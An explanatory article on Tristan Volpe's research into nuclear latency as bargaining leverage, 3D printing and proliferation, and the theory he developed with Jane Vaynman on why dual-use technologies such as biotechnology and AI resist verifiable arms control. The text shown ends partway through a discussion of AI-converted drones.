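# Tristan Volpe on dual-use technology, deception and arms control verification

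## Who is Tristan Volpe, and what did his nuclear research find?

Tristan A. Volpe is a political scientist who studies how technology affects competition and cooperation between states. He teaches defence analysis at the Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey, California, a graduate university that the US Navy runs mainly for military officers. Most of his published work is about nuclear programmes. In it, he studies what a government can gain from being able to build a bomb without building one, and how other governments work out whether a nuclear plant has a military purpose. The problem of telling civilian programmes from military ones led to a general theory of arms control, which he published with the political scientist Jane Vaynman in 2023, and later to their joint work on artificial intelligence.

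Volpe graduated from the University of California, Los Angeles, in 2007 and received his doctorate from George Washington University in 2015. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, helped fund his doctoral research. He had moved to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, by the time it launched one of his articles at the event *3-D Printing the Bomb* (2015). His NPS Foundation profile, *Tristan Volpe, PhD*, lists the Robert O. Keohane Award, given for the best article in the journal *International Organization* by an untenured scholar. He has been a tenured associate professor since 2025. In 2026 he is on sabbatical at the Berlin office of the IFSH, a Hamburg peace research institute, where, according to IFSH's *Prof Dr Tristan Volpe*, he works on arms control and emerging technologies. His employer is part of the US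 Department of Defense, but he writes in a personal capacity.

### Bargaining with the capacity to build a bomb

Dual-use technology has both civilian and military applications, and a uranium enrichment plant is a standard example. Natural uranium contains less than one per cent of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Gas centrifuges can raise that share to three to five per cent for ordinary power reactor fuel, or to about ninety per cent for the core of a bomb. Because the same machines can do both, finding centrifuges does not prove that a country has a weapons programme. Reprocessing plants, which separate plutonium from spent reactor fuel, pose the same problem. Highly enriched uranium and plutonium are the fissile material of nuclear weapons, and obtaining one or the other is the main obstacle to building a bomb.

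Nuclear latency is specialists' term for the ability to build nuclear weapons in a state that has not built them. States have it to different degrees. One may be struggling to keep its first centrifuges running, while another already has a stockpile of fissile material.

Volpe began by asking why some states reach this stage and then stay there, sometimes for decades. Waiting looks unwise, since an enrichment plant can attract sanctions or an air strike but gives none of the protection of a finished weapon. Other scholars had suggested that a government may not want to lose an ally's protection, may be fixing technical faults, may really want the electricity, or may never have made up its mind. In his dissertation, *Proliferation Persuasion*, Volpe (2015) added that some governments wait because the unfinished programme is useful in negotiations. The Central Intelligence Agency had noticed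 this in 1975, when it reviewed how several American allies had hinted at going nuclear to get something from the United States. It predicted that such cases would become more common.

This is a form of compellence, which means using a threat to make another state act or concede something, rather than to deter it from acting. Compellence is hard even for great powers, so it is surprising that weak states can use it against a superpower. In *Threatening Proliferation*, Volpe (2018) attributes their advantage to the levelling effect of nuclear weapons, since a few bombs let a weak state offset the conventional forces of a much stronger rival. An ally's bomb worries its protector because it could draw the protector into a local war and narrow its freedom of action. In either case, the stronger state may prefer to make concessions before the weaker one has a bomb.

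But US officials will make concessions only if they think this could stop a government from building the bomb. The government making the threat therefore has to convince them of two claims that are in tension: that it will build the bomb if they refuse, and that it will hold back if they agree.

Volpe (2017), in *Atomic Leverage*, ties the credibility of a state's threat to build a weapon and its promise of restraint to how much nuclear technology it already has. At low latency, a government with a few laboratories and no way to make fissile material can easily promise restraint, but its threat isn't credible, so nobody will offer anything in return. As its capacity grows, the threat becomes more credible and the promise less so, because a state that could assemble a weapon quickly could also break its word before anyone had time to respond. To be believed, it must then accept a burden, such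 as limits on how fast it could produce a weapon or the involvement of outside mediators. Volpe adds that nuclear programmes become harder to redirect as they mature. Past some point, a convincing promise would require the state to give up more than the other side is offering.

Bargaining leverage therefore rises and then falls as latency increases, a curve Volpe compares to an upside-down "U" in his interview with the NPS Foundation. The book-length version of the argument, *Leveraging Latency* (Volpe, 2023), depends on where the curve peaks. The summary accompanying New Books Network's podcast interview, *Tristan A. Volpe, "Leveraging Latency"*, puts the peak at the capacity to produce fissile material. Volpe is more exact in the earlier chapter, where he argues that a state enters the favourable zone when it *first* acquires that capacity, and that further increases bring diminishing returns.

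North Korea, one of the book's four cases, has been on both sides of the peak. In the early 1990s it had a small reactor and a plant for separating plutonium at Yongbyon, and it threatened to make plutonium for weapons unless the United States provided energy assistance. It froze those facilities under the Agreed Framework of October 1994. In return, the United States agreed to arrange two power reactors and, until they were ready, 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year. The threat was serious enough to make the United States negotiate. In Volpe's reading, North Korea's promise was also credible, partly because US officials knew that the regime's survival depended for a time on the energy imports that came with the deal.

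By 2007 North Korea had tested a nuclear device and was bargaining again, this time over disabling the programme. It could now make a far more severe threat, but to offset that threat it would have needed to make a much stronger promise than in 1994, which the government was reluctant to do. The comparison fits the theory well, although the 1994 agreement itself collapsed after American officials confronted North Korea in 2002 with evidence of a secret enrichment effort. The sweet spot explains how a state extracts a concession, but the restraint it gives in exchange may not last.

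In the 1960s, Japanese officials threatened to keep their civil nuclear programme free of restrictions while they pressed for the return of Okinawa, which the United States had administered since the Second World War and handed back in 1972. Their assurance that Japan would not build a bomb was credible because the governing coalitions in Tokyo came to depend politically on staying non-nuclear. West Germany used the prospect of a bomb to seek military assistance and firmer American defence commitments. Iran tried from 2003, after its enrichment site at Natanz was exposed, to use its nuclear programme as a bargaining asset while under pressure over it. Factional conflict in Tehran undermined its promises for years. Volpe concludes that a state with such an advanced programme can still reassure others, but only by making large sacrifices at the outset for modest rewards.

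These cases define the lower edge of the zone better than the upper one. It is reasonably clear whether a country can make fissile material, but there is no similarly clear point at which it has too many centrifuges or too much plutonium, because that also depends on who governs the country and what it will do to reassure others.

### How close is too close?

Matthew Fuhrmann, a political scientist at Texas A&M University who wrote *Influence Without Arms*, disputes the downward half of Volpe's curve. In *U.S. Allies and Adversaries Are Attempting Nuclear Deterrence without Weapons* (2025), he cites Volpe's book and argues that being technologically closer to a bomb is better for deterrence. He accepts that a state must persuade others it is not determined to build nuclear weapons, but he treats this as a separate matter of political intent, which a government can settle while keeping an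 advanced capability.

Fuhrmann argues that a latent nuclear state can influence others in three ways. It can threaten to acquire a bomb, which is the method Volpe studies. It can threaten to assemble one after being attacked and retaliate later. Or it can get so close to a bomb that others can't be sure it doesn't already have one. Being close to a bomb clearly helps with the last two. Drawing on twenty case studies and a set of statistical models, he reports that states with enrichment or reprocessing plants and a restrained programme have fewer crises, closer foreign policy alignment with their rivals and, if they are US allies, more American troops on their soil. If a government with such plants is racing for the bomb, deterrence is less reliable and it risks a preventive attack.

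Japan is a difficult case for Volpe's account. It can produce fissile material on a large scale and could build a simple weapon quickly, yet, as Fuhrmann points out, nobody thinks it is rushing to do so. If large capacity alone made promises hard to believe, Japan's should be in doubt. Volpe can explain the case because he allows that domestic politics may make an assurance durable, but politics then explains much of what the amount of technology was supposed to explain.

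Fuhrmann and Volpe disagree partly because they measure different things. Fuhrmann counts outcomes such as crises that never occur, while Volpe asks whether a particular demand won a particular concession, and a capability may serve one purpose well and the other badly. The two are hard to separate in North Korea's case. In the early 1990s the CIA estimated that there was about an even chance that the country already had one or two bombs, and Fuhrmann suggests that this uncertainty may have made some US officials wary of using force in 1994. Fear that North Korea already had the weapon may therefore have contributed to the deal that Volpe explains by a moderate threat and a believable promise.

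Recent events do not settle the matter either. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025. Volpe's theory implies that a country with such an advanced programme would struggle to reassure anyone, and Fuhrmann had warned two months earlier that American and Israeli beliefs about Iran's intentions were adding to calls for preventive action. The two scholars agree that a country too far from a bomb gains little by threatening to build one, and Fuhrmann thinks this is true of Poland, which has no enrichment or reprocessing. Their arguments also share a weakness, which Fuhrmann acknowledges. Threatening to build a bomb influences the United States only while it opposes that outcome, and President Donald Trump has in the past endorsed a Japanese bomb. Volpe reviewed Fuhrmann's book in 2026 for a roundtable of the Jervis Forum, a scholarly review series, according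 to the IFSH's publication list.

### 3D printing and the security dilemma

Volpe and Fuhrmann both assume that outsiders can estimate fairly well how close a government is to a bomb and what it wants. In his research on 3D printing, Volpe examines what happens when technology makes that estimate less reliable. In 3D printing, which engineers call additive manufacturing, a machine follows a digital "build file" and lays down thin layers of material until the part is complete. Older machine tools cut the part out of a larger block.

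Volpe first wrote about the subject in *3-D Printing the Bomb?* (Volpe and Kroenig 2015), which compared building a nuclear weapon to a giant jigsaw puzzle in which collecting the pieces is one of the hardest tasks. A state that tries to buy or make centrifuge parts tends to reveal its plans. Volpe and Kroenig warned that with a printer and the right files, it could make many of the parts at home, cheaply and with little skill, before anyone noticed. They wanted the United States to lead an international response with new multilateral frameworks, updated export controls and technical fixes.

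Amy Nelson, then a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, responded within weeks in *The Truth About 3-D Printing and Nuclear Proliferation*. Nelson (2015) agreed that the technology was changing proliferation but thought the concern should be guns rather than nuclear weapons. People were already printing guns. A Texas group had posted files for a handgun on its website, and users had downloaded them more than 100,000 times before they came down. Printing centrifuges would be harder. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose member states coordinate their export controls, already restricted maraging steel, the strong alloy that centrifuge components require, including the powder a printer would use. Printed parts also needed a great deal of skilled finishing.

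Nelson argued more broadly that designs for every sort of weapon were becoming digital, and that export regimes built to control objects are poorly suited to controlling information. A campaign about nuclear weapons alone might draw money and attention away from this broader problem. She recommended specific controls instead of new multilateral frameworks, beginning with printers that melt and fuse metal powder. A contributor to the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt's PRIF Blog wrote that nobody could print the core of a nuclear weapon or an entire gas centrifuge, but that the technology still deserved watching.

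Four years later, Volpe returned to the question with a theory. *Dual-use Distinguishability* (Volpe, 2019) begins from the security dilemma, in which what one state does for its own safety makes others feel less safe, so they arm in response. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the severity of the dilemma depends on whether attacking is easier than defending and whether states can tell offensive forces from defensive ones. When defence is easier than offence and visibly different from it, a state can protect itself without frightening its neighbours.

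That second test does not fit a nuclear programme that has produced no weapons, because there is no force yet to classify as offensive or defensive. The neighbours see a stock of equipment and knowledge, and they want to know whether it will be used for power stations or bombs. Volpe therefore replaces the offence-defence distinction with a civilian-military one. He uses the term "dual-use distinguishability" for how easily outsiders can tell civilian from military uses, and he and Vaynman later extended the idea from nuclear programmes to arms control in general.

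A suspected weapons programme can make its owner less secure. Rivals may start their own programmes. They may also attack early, to prevent a shift in power and because threats of force lose credibility once the target has a bomb. A government with peaceful aims can try to prevent these reactions by limiting its capacity and admitting inspectors, by depending on foreign suppliers who could cut it off, or by asking outside powers to guarantee its promises. A state bargaining with its latency has to offer much the same assurances, and all of them work better when other governments can see what the programme is for.

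A new technology can alter this situation by making fissile material or bomb components easier, faster or more secret to produce, or by changing the information available about motives. In Volpe's account, it affects the security dilemma only if it adds to the capacity to make weapons. If it does, its effect on information determines how dangerous the result is. He takes seriously the possibility that 3D printing adds nothing to that capacity, since states have long been able to make basic centrifuges in simple workshops.

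In the first of his two main scenarios, a government uses printing to hide weapons work. A conventional factory's moulds and special tools reveal what it makes, but a hall full of printers looks much the same whatever it is making, and the files that control the printers can be emailed across a border. A government could therefore set up a weapons production line openly and call it part of its energy industry. Volpe uses an example from his earlier work, in which a company has developed a way to print reactor fuel, and an inspector on a routine visit finds a build file for a spherical plutonium object in its database. The company says the file belongs to an experimental project. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids states without nuclear weapons from manufacturing them but lists no prohibited technologies, so the inspector has grounds for suspicion but no clear violation.

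The severity depends on how far the line between civilian and military nuclear programmes blurs. If it blurs partially, governments that want weapons gain deniability and can delay a hostile reaction, while governments that want only electricity have to work harder to prove it. Volpe expects mild security dilemmas for both. If nobody can tell the programmes apart, any nuclear investment looks like a threat, and a state can reassure others only by building nothing. But abstaining is also dangerous, because a rival might assemble weapons in secret and reveal them once it is too late to respond. States would hedge with secret programmes and strike each other's plants early. Something close to this existed just after 1945, when nuclear technology had no civilian use that a government could cite. Volpe thought 3D printing could bring it back only through a very large advance, such as a breakthrough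 in enrichment or a sharp cut in the fissile material a bomb requires.

In the other scenario, the same digital technology has the opposite effect, because printers generate records. Manufacturers had already fitted some metal printers with remote sensors to collect data for business purposes, and Volpe and his Carnegie colleague Wyatt Hoffman had suggested in 2018 that a network of such machines could form an "Internet of Nuclear Things". Suppliers could follow a sensitive file, a machine and a batch of material from sale to use. The International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that civilian nuclear material stays civilian, could compare a government's declarations with what its factories had actually made. Over time the data would show what ordinary peaceful production looks like. A government with a weapons programme would have to fake that pattern or keep the programme off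 the network, which would attract attention. Other governments could then expand their energy programmes without alarming their neighbours, much as Jervis had argued that the security dilemma eases when states can tell offensive forces from defensive ones.

In 2015, Volpe and Kroenig assumed that printing would make bombs both easier to build and harder to detect. In the 2019 article, Volpe treats these as separate effects. He allows that printing may make bombs only negligibly easier to build, and argues that it could make them easier to detect. He also addresses some of Nelson's criticism. She had objected that the technical obstacles were still large, and he now advises that export controls may be premature until the specific risks are clearer. He does not address her claim that conventional weapons are the more pressing danger.

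Volpe acknowledges that he had little evidence to test these ideas. No public source showed a state using 3D printing for a nuclear weapon, and he describes the article as a refinement of theory that lists signs for later researchers to watch for. The favourable scenario also depends on cooperation that nobody had yet secured. Companies would have to let outsiders see commercially valuable data, and everyone would need confidence that no one had altered it. No single government controls the technology, so Volpe recommends that manufacturers, the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the International Atomic Energy Agency start working on these arrangements while the industry is still young.

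## Why do some dual-use technologies come under arms control while others do not?

In his work on 3D printing, Volpe mostly treated information as reassuring, because outsiders who could see more of a peaceful nuclear programme had less to fear from it. But openness can also put a government at risk, since a rival's inspectors who enter a factory to count one kind of missile may also learn how the government builds its others. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Andrew Coe had studied this problem before Vaynman and Volpe combined it with his idea of distinguishability.

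### What inspectors learn by accident

Arms races are expensive, and two rivals could in principle save money by agreeing to the balance of power they would reach anyway. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that rivals seldom do this because each fears the other will cheat, and neither will dispel that fear by allowing unlimited inspections, which would reveal too much else. An agreement has to provide enough information to expose cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side learns how to win a war.

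Their model has two states. State B can try to arm in secret while state A watches. Each attempt costs B an amount k and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, A still detects it with probability τ. G is what B gains from having the weapon, compared with its position if A catches and punishes it. S is the total saving that a deal creates, all of which A could offer B as a reward, and δ is the weight both states give to the next period relative to the present one. A deal deters secret arming if:

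δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right-hand side is B's expected profit from cheating. The left-hand side is B's expected loss, since B forfeits the reward if the weapon appears or if A catches the failed attempt. Better monitoring raises τ, so the deal needs a minimum level of monitoring to hold.

If A's own intelligence falls short of the minimum needed to deter cheating, B can make up the difference by admitting inspectors. But openness may also improve A's prospects in a war or an arms race, and past some point A would do better to exploit what it has learned than to keep the agreement. A deal with inspections is therefore possible only if B can safely allow enough monitoring to deter cheating. In this model, if inspections revealed nothing beyond compliance, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

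In Iraq after 1991, no level of inspection could verify compliance without also threatening the regime's security. The office that concealed Iraq's weapons programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, so inspectors who investigated the programmes would learn about his security. At the time, the United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him. Iraq kept obstructing inspections even after it suspended the programmes.

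Negotiators can sometimes ease the trade-off. In the talks that led to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States first demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", then concluded it could not accept them on its own soil. It later proposed access to a single production plant and devised a sensor that could detect a banned missile leaving the plant without revealing the design of permitted ones.

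### Distinguishability and integration

Vaynman and Volpe (2023) ask in *Dual Use Deception* what makes this trade-off mild for some technologies and severe for others. They point out that almost every technology has some civilian use, so the label "dual-use" cannot explain why governments have limited battleships and missiles but not cyber weapons. They look instead at two properties that vary across technologies.

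The first is Volpe's distinguishability, which the 2023 article breaks into four attributes:

- **Physical characteristics.** A battleship looks different from a cargo vessel, whereas a microscopic pathogen may be the same in a vaccine laboratory and a weapon.
- **Development pathways.** Some technologies need the same equipment and techniques for both purposes, and others need separate production lines.
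- **Deployment patterns.** Armed forces may base and operate the technology in ways that civilians do not.
- **Conversion speed.** The longer it takes to turn a civilian product into a weapon, the more time others have to notice.

The second property, integration, is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Its first attribute is the range of uses, which is narrow for nuclear technology and very broad for aircraft. Its second is marginal cost, the cost of each additional unit, which matters because cheap technologies spread into more products.

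An agreement needs more monitoring when distinguishability is low, and integration makes that monitoring more dangerous. Suppose two countries agree to ban armed drones but allow unarmed ones. Inspectors would have to visit civilian drone factories, where they could learn about other military drones that use similar parts, the country's capacity to produce more in wartime, and commercial secrets such as the design of a power system. A rival could use what its inspectors learned to plan sabotage or help its own industry.

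Vaynman and Volpe grade each property as high or low, which produces four predictions.

| | High distinguishability | Low distinguishability |
|---|---|---|
| **Low integration** | *Permissive zone.* Best prospects: the technology itself creates few obstacles. | *Detection constraint.* Modest prospects: states need intrusive inspections but can often tolerate them. |
| **High integration** | *Disclosure constraint.* Modest prospects: states rely on their own intelligence or restrict what inspectors may see. | *Dead zone.* Worst prospects: states need intrusive inspections and cannot tolerate them. |

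### Twenty-nine episodes

To test the predictions, the authors listed 24 technologies that states have used as weapons, or as platforms for carrying weapons, in the modern era. Five of these changed enough over time that they split each into two periods, which gives 29 episodes. They checked the list against the text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010 to make sure it included everything governments had managed to limit. They then wrote a case study of each episode, graded the technology, and looked for signs that detection or disclosure problems had shaped the negotiations. Their verdicts are as follows.

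| Zone | Episodes | Strong support | Moderate | Neutral | Contrary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Detection constraint | 6 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Disclosure constraint | 16 | 13 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Dead zone | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **29** | **23** | **1** | **5** | **0** |

The list leaves out anything that cannot be a weapon or a weapon platform by itself, including components such as fuel pumps, enabling technologies such as electricity, support functions such as communications, and means of production such as machine tools. In their online appendix, Vaynman and Volpe provisionally grade twelve excluded technologies, and ten of them, including semiconductors, high-performance computers and 3D printing, would fall in the dead zone. Vaynman and Volpe know of no international agreement limiting these technologies, so including them would have made the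 results look even better.

The article does not count the lack of treaties on enabling technologies, such as engines and computers, as further support for its theory, because governments had little reason to want limits on them in the first place. Countries competing to improve these technologies can both benefit, so the lack of a treaty is weak evidence about verification. This is a sensible precaution, but it means that none of the 29 episodes directly tests the theory on an enabling technology. The article still closes by applying the theory to artificial intelligence, which it describes as an enabling technology.

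### Rockets and satellites

The article's most detailed evidence comes from two technologies that changed zones during the Cold War. In 1964 the United States proposed that both superpowers freeze their numbers of long-range missiles and other nuclear delivery systems. The Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the missile force, so the Soviet Union could have stockpiled missiles and claimed they were for space exploration. US intelligence had reported this overlap in 1962. The American plan would have required each country to declare its rocket factories, announce every launch and let inspectors see the vehicle beforehand. The Soviet Union rejected inspections, and the talks failed.

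By the early 1970s, missiles and space launchers had become more distinct. Space launchers had grown larger and still flew from well-known sites after days of preparation, while the superpowers had moved their missiles into hardened underground silos. In a 1971 estimate, US intelligence analysts could easily tell the two apart. In the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) of that decade, the United States no longer demanded inspections, and it agreed on limits with the Soviet Union. Later treaties provided for missile inspections, but these were no longer needed to distinguish missiles from space launchers.

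Satellite surveillance had improved over the same years, and Coe and Vaynman had credited this improvement with the success of SALT. Vaynman and Volpe reply that the United States could already identify the main Soviet space facilities in 1962, and that the 1971 estimate focused on differences in the rockets. But their appendix acknowledges that those differences became easier to observe as satellites improved, so both the differences and the better satellites probably mattered. The theory also treats rockets as a niche technology that can be inspected with little risk, yet the appendix shows that US officials worried in 1964 that inspectors might learn about American warheads.

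Space technology, by contrast, became harder to control. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit but contains no verification provisions. US officials judged at the time that their own intelligence could identify a Soviet violation. Over the next decade, both countries developed spacecraft that could manoeuvre and dock, which meant they could approach a satellite either to repair it or to wreck it. Satellites were also becoming essential to conventional forces and to industries such as shipping, so inspecting them closely would reveal much more than before.

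The superpowers discussed limits on anti-satellite weapons in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89, but failed to reach agreement each time. Soviet negotiators wanted a ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans insisted that the shuttle was civilian but struggled to find a way for the Soviets to verify this. In a 1984 report to Congress, the Reagan administration said it was "impossible to verify compliance" with a comprehensive ban because systems built for other purposes could attack satellites, and that the disclosures from inspections could "create an unacceptable risk".

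A government's public reasons for refusing a treaty are weak evidence by themselves. Reagan had announced a major missile defence effort the year before and may have had other motives for keeping space open to weapons. But officials under President Jimmy Carter, who sought a verifiable ban, had privately concluded in 1977 that verification "would be extremely difficult". Poor relations between the superpowers do not fully explain the failures. The two countries signed the second SALT agreement in June 1979, while the first anti-satellite talks were stalling, and agreed on elaborate missile inspections in 1987 and 1991. This comparison is the best evidence in the article, because the same two governments reached agreement on one technology and not on the other. However, the article cites a 2022 history by Aaron Bateman for a different view of the later talks.

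### Nuclear plants and battleships

Outsiders find it hard to tell whether nuclear technology, like space technology, is being used for civilian or military purposes, so the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 relies on international inspectors. The authors argue that governments could accept inspectors because a nuclear plant is isolated from most other military and economic activity. West German officials feared in 1967 that the Soviet Union would use inspections for industrial espionage, but their concern was limited to nuclear technology. They also saw an advantage in letting the Soviets confirm that they were not building a bomb. Reid Pauly, whom the article again cites as a dissenting voice, has written about the "upside" of the dual-use dilemma, which is the deniability it gives to states with nuclear programmes.

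Naval powers faced the opposite problem after the First World War. Shipyards held many secrets, but battleships took years to build and anyone could recognise one by its heavy guns and armour. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships and aircraft carriers but did not provide for inspections. Each country relied on its own intelligence, which arms control specialists call national technical means, to check on the others. Britain's Admiralty thought investigation "clearly unnecessary", according to records that Coe and Vaynman quote.

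### A treaty in the dead zone

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development and possession of biological weapons, although biotechnology is in the dead zone. Its drafters left out a verification system because inspections would have been too intrusive for the Soviet Union and, as biology spread through science and industry, for many others. The Soviet Union signed and then expanded its weapons programme, which other governments found hard to detect.

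Vaynman and Volpe offer a political explanation for why the United States accepted the Biological Weapons Convention without a verification protocol. The United States had already decided to give up its own biological weapons, saw little military value in them, and assumed that the Soviet Union would have little reason to cheat. They suggest that it might never have accepted the convention had it understood Soviet intentions. An attempt to add a verification protocol had collapsed by 2002. A review conference in 2022 made room for new talks on compliance and verification, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (2025), an American security organisation, has since compiled options for collecting and analysing data that might distinguish peaceful research from hostile work.

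In a chapter of *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, Volpe (2024) considers what governments can do when they cannot verify a ban. One option is to control a narrow part of the technology that is easier to recognise. The Missile Technology Control Regime, an export control arrangement formed in 1987, did this for drones that could carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. But smaller drones then came to dominate the market, and by 2012 the rules covered only 7 per cent of drone systems.

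Volpe also suggests restricting behaviour instead of possession. The United States has promoted a norm against destroying satellites in tests, because any country that tracks objects in orbit can see the debris. Under such rules, however, others can respond only after the harm is done. For biology, they would also need to tell an attack from a natural outbreak, so Volpe wants stronger international means of attributing attacks.

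Paxton (2024), the editor of the collection, thinks the ambiguity may not last throughout a weapons programme. Early research can look entirely peaceful, but a state that goes on to test delivery methods and stockpile an agent has fewer innocent explanations. He recommends paying more attention to why and how states pursue biological weapons, and less to the technology.

### Does the evidence support the theory?

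Vaynman and Volpe both graded the technologies and judged whether each outcome fitted their predictions. They published their codebook and case studies, so others can check the grades, but knowing the outcomes could have influenced some of their decisions. They gave chemical and biological technology identical grades, judging that both had military uses that were hard to distinguish from civilian ones, were little integrated into armed forces, and were highly integrated into the civilian economy. Their assumption that governments care most about military secrets would put both under the detection constraint. They put chemical technology there, and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 does have intrusive inspections, but they put biotechnology in the dead zone.

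Vaynman and Volpe separated the two by examining whether military or commercial concerns had mattered more in each set of negotiations. The chemical industry had fewer valuable secrets left by the 1990s and eventually accepted inspections, whereas biotechnology companies fought them. This explanation is plausible, but Vaynman and Volpe used the way the negotiations went to decide which prediction about them should apply.

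Aircraft raise a similar difficulty. The 2023 data list fixed-wing aircraft as highly distinguishable from 1903 to 2020, yet Coe and Vaynman quote officials between the world wars who could not separate civil from military aviation and gave up on limits partly for that reason. A separate entry for early aviation would probably have helped the theory by adding a case of failed arms control to the dead zone. It would also have changed the grade that the present "strong" verdict is based on.

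The theory's boldest claim is about the dead zone, which contains only five episodes. One is the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans a whole class of weapons even though the authors expect agreements in the dead zone to fail. They count it as moderate support because it lacks verification and the Soviet Union broke it, but a stricter judge could count it against them. Another is motor vehicles, for which the table records no agreement and no attempt at one. By the authors' own reasoning about engines and computers, that case reveals little. In the other three episodes, cyber weapons, later drones and later space technology, governments considered limits but did not agree on them.

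The prediction of "modest prospects" in the two middle zones can fit either success or failure. Both the missile freeze that collapsed in the 1960s and the Non-Proliferation Treaty count as strong support for it. Vaynman and Volpe respond that they are trying to explain the constraints negotiators face and the kind of monitoring they choose, as well as whether they sign. On that view, a case supports the theory if the participants worried about the problem it predicts. But the argument then depends mostly on records of what negotiators said and feared, and the total of 23 out of 29 is weaker evidence than it appears.

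More broadly, they defend their argument as describing the effect of technology "all else being equal", without claiming that technology determines the outcome. They accept that the balance of power, domestic politics and enforcement matter. But some of their language is stronger, as when they write that detection and disclosure problems "doom" agreements in the dead zone. A tendency found in a handful of cases cannot show that an agreement there is impossible.

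Other writers begin with politics. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, doubts that hostile states will limit weapons they consider critical to their goals, which would make verification a secondary problem. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) presents the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 as the product of several aims, including stability and American advantage. Neither account explains well why the superpowers could agree to limit missiles but not satellites, unless they also valued the two differently.

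Vaynman and Volpe suggest, as an idea for later research, that the influence of politics may depend on the technology. China seems unwilling to discuss limits until it catches up with the United States. If it catches up by building nuclear missiles, they expect dual-use problems to add little difficulty, but a race in cyber or space weapons could prevent an agreement even if both governments wanted one. Vaynman has since written a book about the political side. According to the summary in New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), she argues that uncertainty caused by leadership changes or social unrest can make arms control possible. She also examines why some agreements have intrusive verification and others very little, a difference she and Volpe attributed to technology in their 2023 article.

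## Why do Vaynman and Volpe think AI resists arms control, and what do they propose?

By 2023 many people assumed that international institutions could not manage artificial intelligence, but few explained why. At the end of their article, Vaynman and Volpe write that uncertainty about AI's uses may be an obstacle for now, but that their theory predicts arms control will fail even after that uncertainty fades.

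Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI systems to look much like civilian ones from the outside, because any sign of a system's purpose would lie deep in its source code. Even if distinct military systems did emerge, inspectors would have to examine their inner workings to recognise them. But armed forces and companies are building AI into many other things, so a government that opened one system to inspectors might also expose weapons and products that the agreement did not cover. They think governments would refuse such inspections, even if they would gain from limits on both sides. Vaynman and Volpe therefore put AI in the dead zone, along with cyber weapons.

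The point about source code probably understates the difficulty. A modern AI model's behaviour depends mostly on billions of numbers set during training, which even its developers cannot read like a program's code. The same model can summarise medical records for a hospital and intelligence reports for an army. An inspector with complete access might learn many secrets and still not know what the model was for.

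Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating what states do instead of what they possess. Other governments would watch for the effects of an action and would not need to inspect the system behind it. They admit that nobody could respond to a violation until the damage was done, but they think this may be tolerable when a conventional agreement could not be verified. Volpe later made a similar suggestion for biological weapons.

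Vaynman and Volpe do not say which behaviour an AI rule might cover, though the choice would greatly affect how easily the rule could be checked. A ban on attacking another country's power grid would work much the same whether or not the attacker used AI, because the blackout would be obvious even if the attacker's identity was not. A rule that a person must approve every missile strike would be much harder to check, because the wreckage looks the same whether a person or a machine chose the target.

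### The case against an "IAEA for AI"

Two years later, Vaynman and Volpe returned to AI in "Competition and Collusion", a chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, commissioned the collection with Perry World House, a centre at the University of Pennsylvania. Vaynman, who now teaches at Johns Hopkins University, advised the State Department's arms control bureau from 2022 to 2024, according to the Nuclear Security Working Group's *Dr. Jane Vaynman*. The chapter covers both current AI and artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Vaynman and Volpe define as highly autonomous AI that can match or surpass people at most economically valuable work.

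Some proposals for governing AI call for an inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Vaynman and Volpe consider this "fundamentally flawed" for foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. Inspectors of a foundation model, unlike those who visit an isolated nuclear plant, would probably need to see its algorithms, training data and planned uses, which could expose both military systems and company trade secrets. Vaynman and Volpe conclude that the security risks of such openness "inevitably outweigh" the benefits of restraint.

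"Inevitably" is too strong unless inspectors have to see all of that. Negotiators of the INF Treaty eased the same trade-off with their missile sensor. If a technical check could confirm one fact about an AI model and reveal nothing else, governments might accept it. Vaynman and Volpe cite research on such methods in a footnote but do not assess it.

Their historical evidence is also less direct than they suggest. Their 2023 data left out enabling technologies, so the 23 strongly supportive episodes provide little evidence for or against their verdict on AI. Yet they write in the chapter that their "comprehensive analysis of modern weapon technologies" shows how enabling technologies can sharpen or blur the line between military and civilian uses.

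The exclusion also leaves open the more hopeful possibility that governments unable to limit AI might still be able to limit some of the weapons that use it. No treaty limits engines, but the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe limited armoured vehicles and combat aircraft, which cannot move without them. Vaynman and Volpe take up this possibility in the rest of the chapter, where they stop treating AI as a "superweapon" and ask how it will change existing weapons.

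### How AI could blur the line, and how policy could restore it

Earlier enabling technologies had mixed effects. According to Vaynman and Volpe, the internal combustion engine and stealth technology made military machines easier to tell from civilian ones, while digital computing and advanced manufacturing made them harder to tell apart. They expect AI to make the two harder to distinguish unless governments intervene.

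One reason is that AI shortens the time it takes to turn a civilian product into a weapon. Vaynman and Volpe write that fighters in the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh quickly turned commercial drones into weapons. A network of drones that monitors crops could, with small adjustments, scout a battlefield or carry out strikes, and they think AI could cut the time for such conversions from months to hours. That estimate seems to refer to retraining the software, since people would still have to obtain explosives and fit them to the drones.

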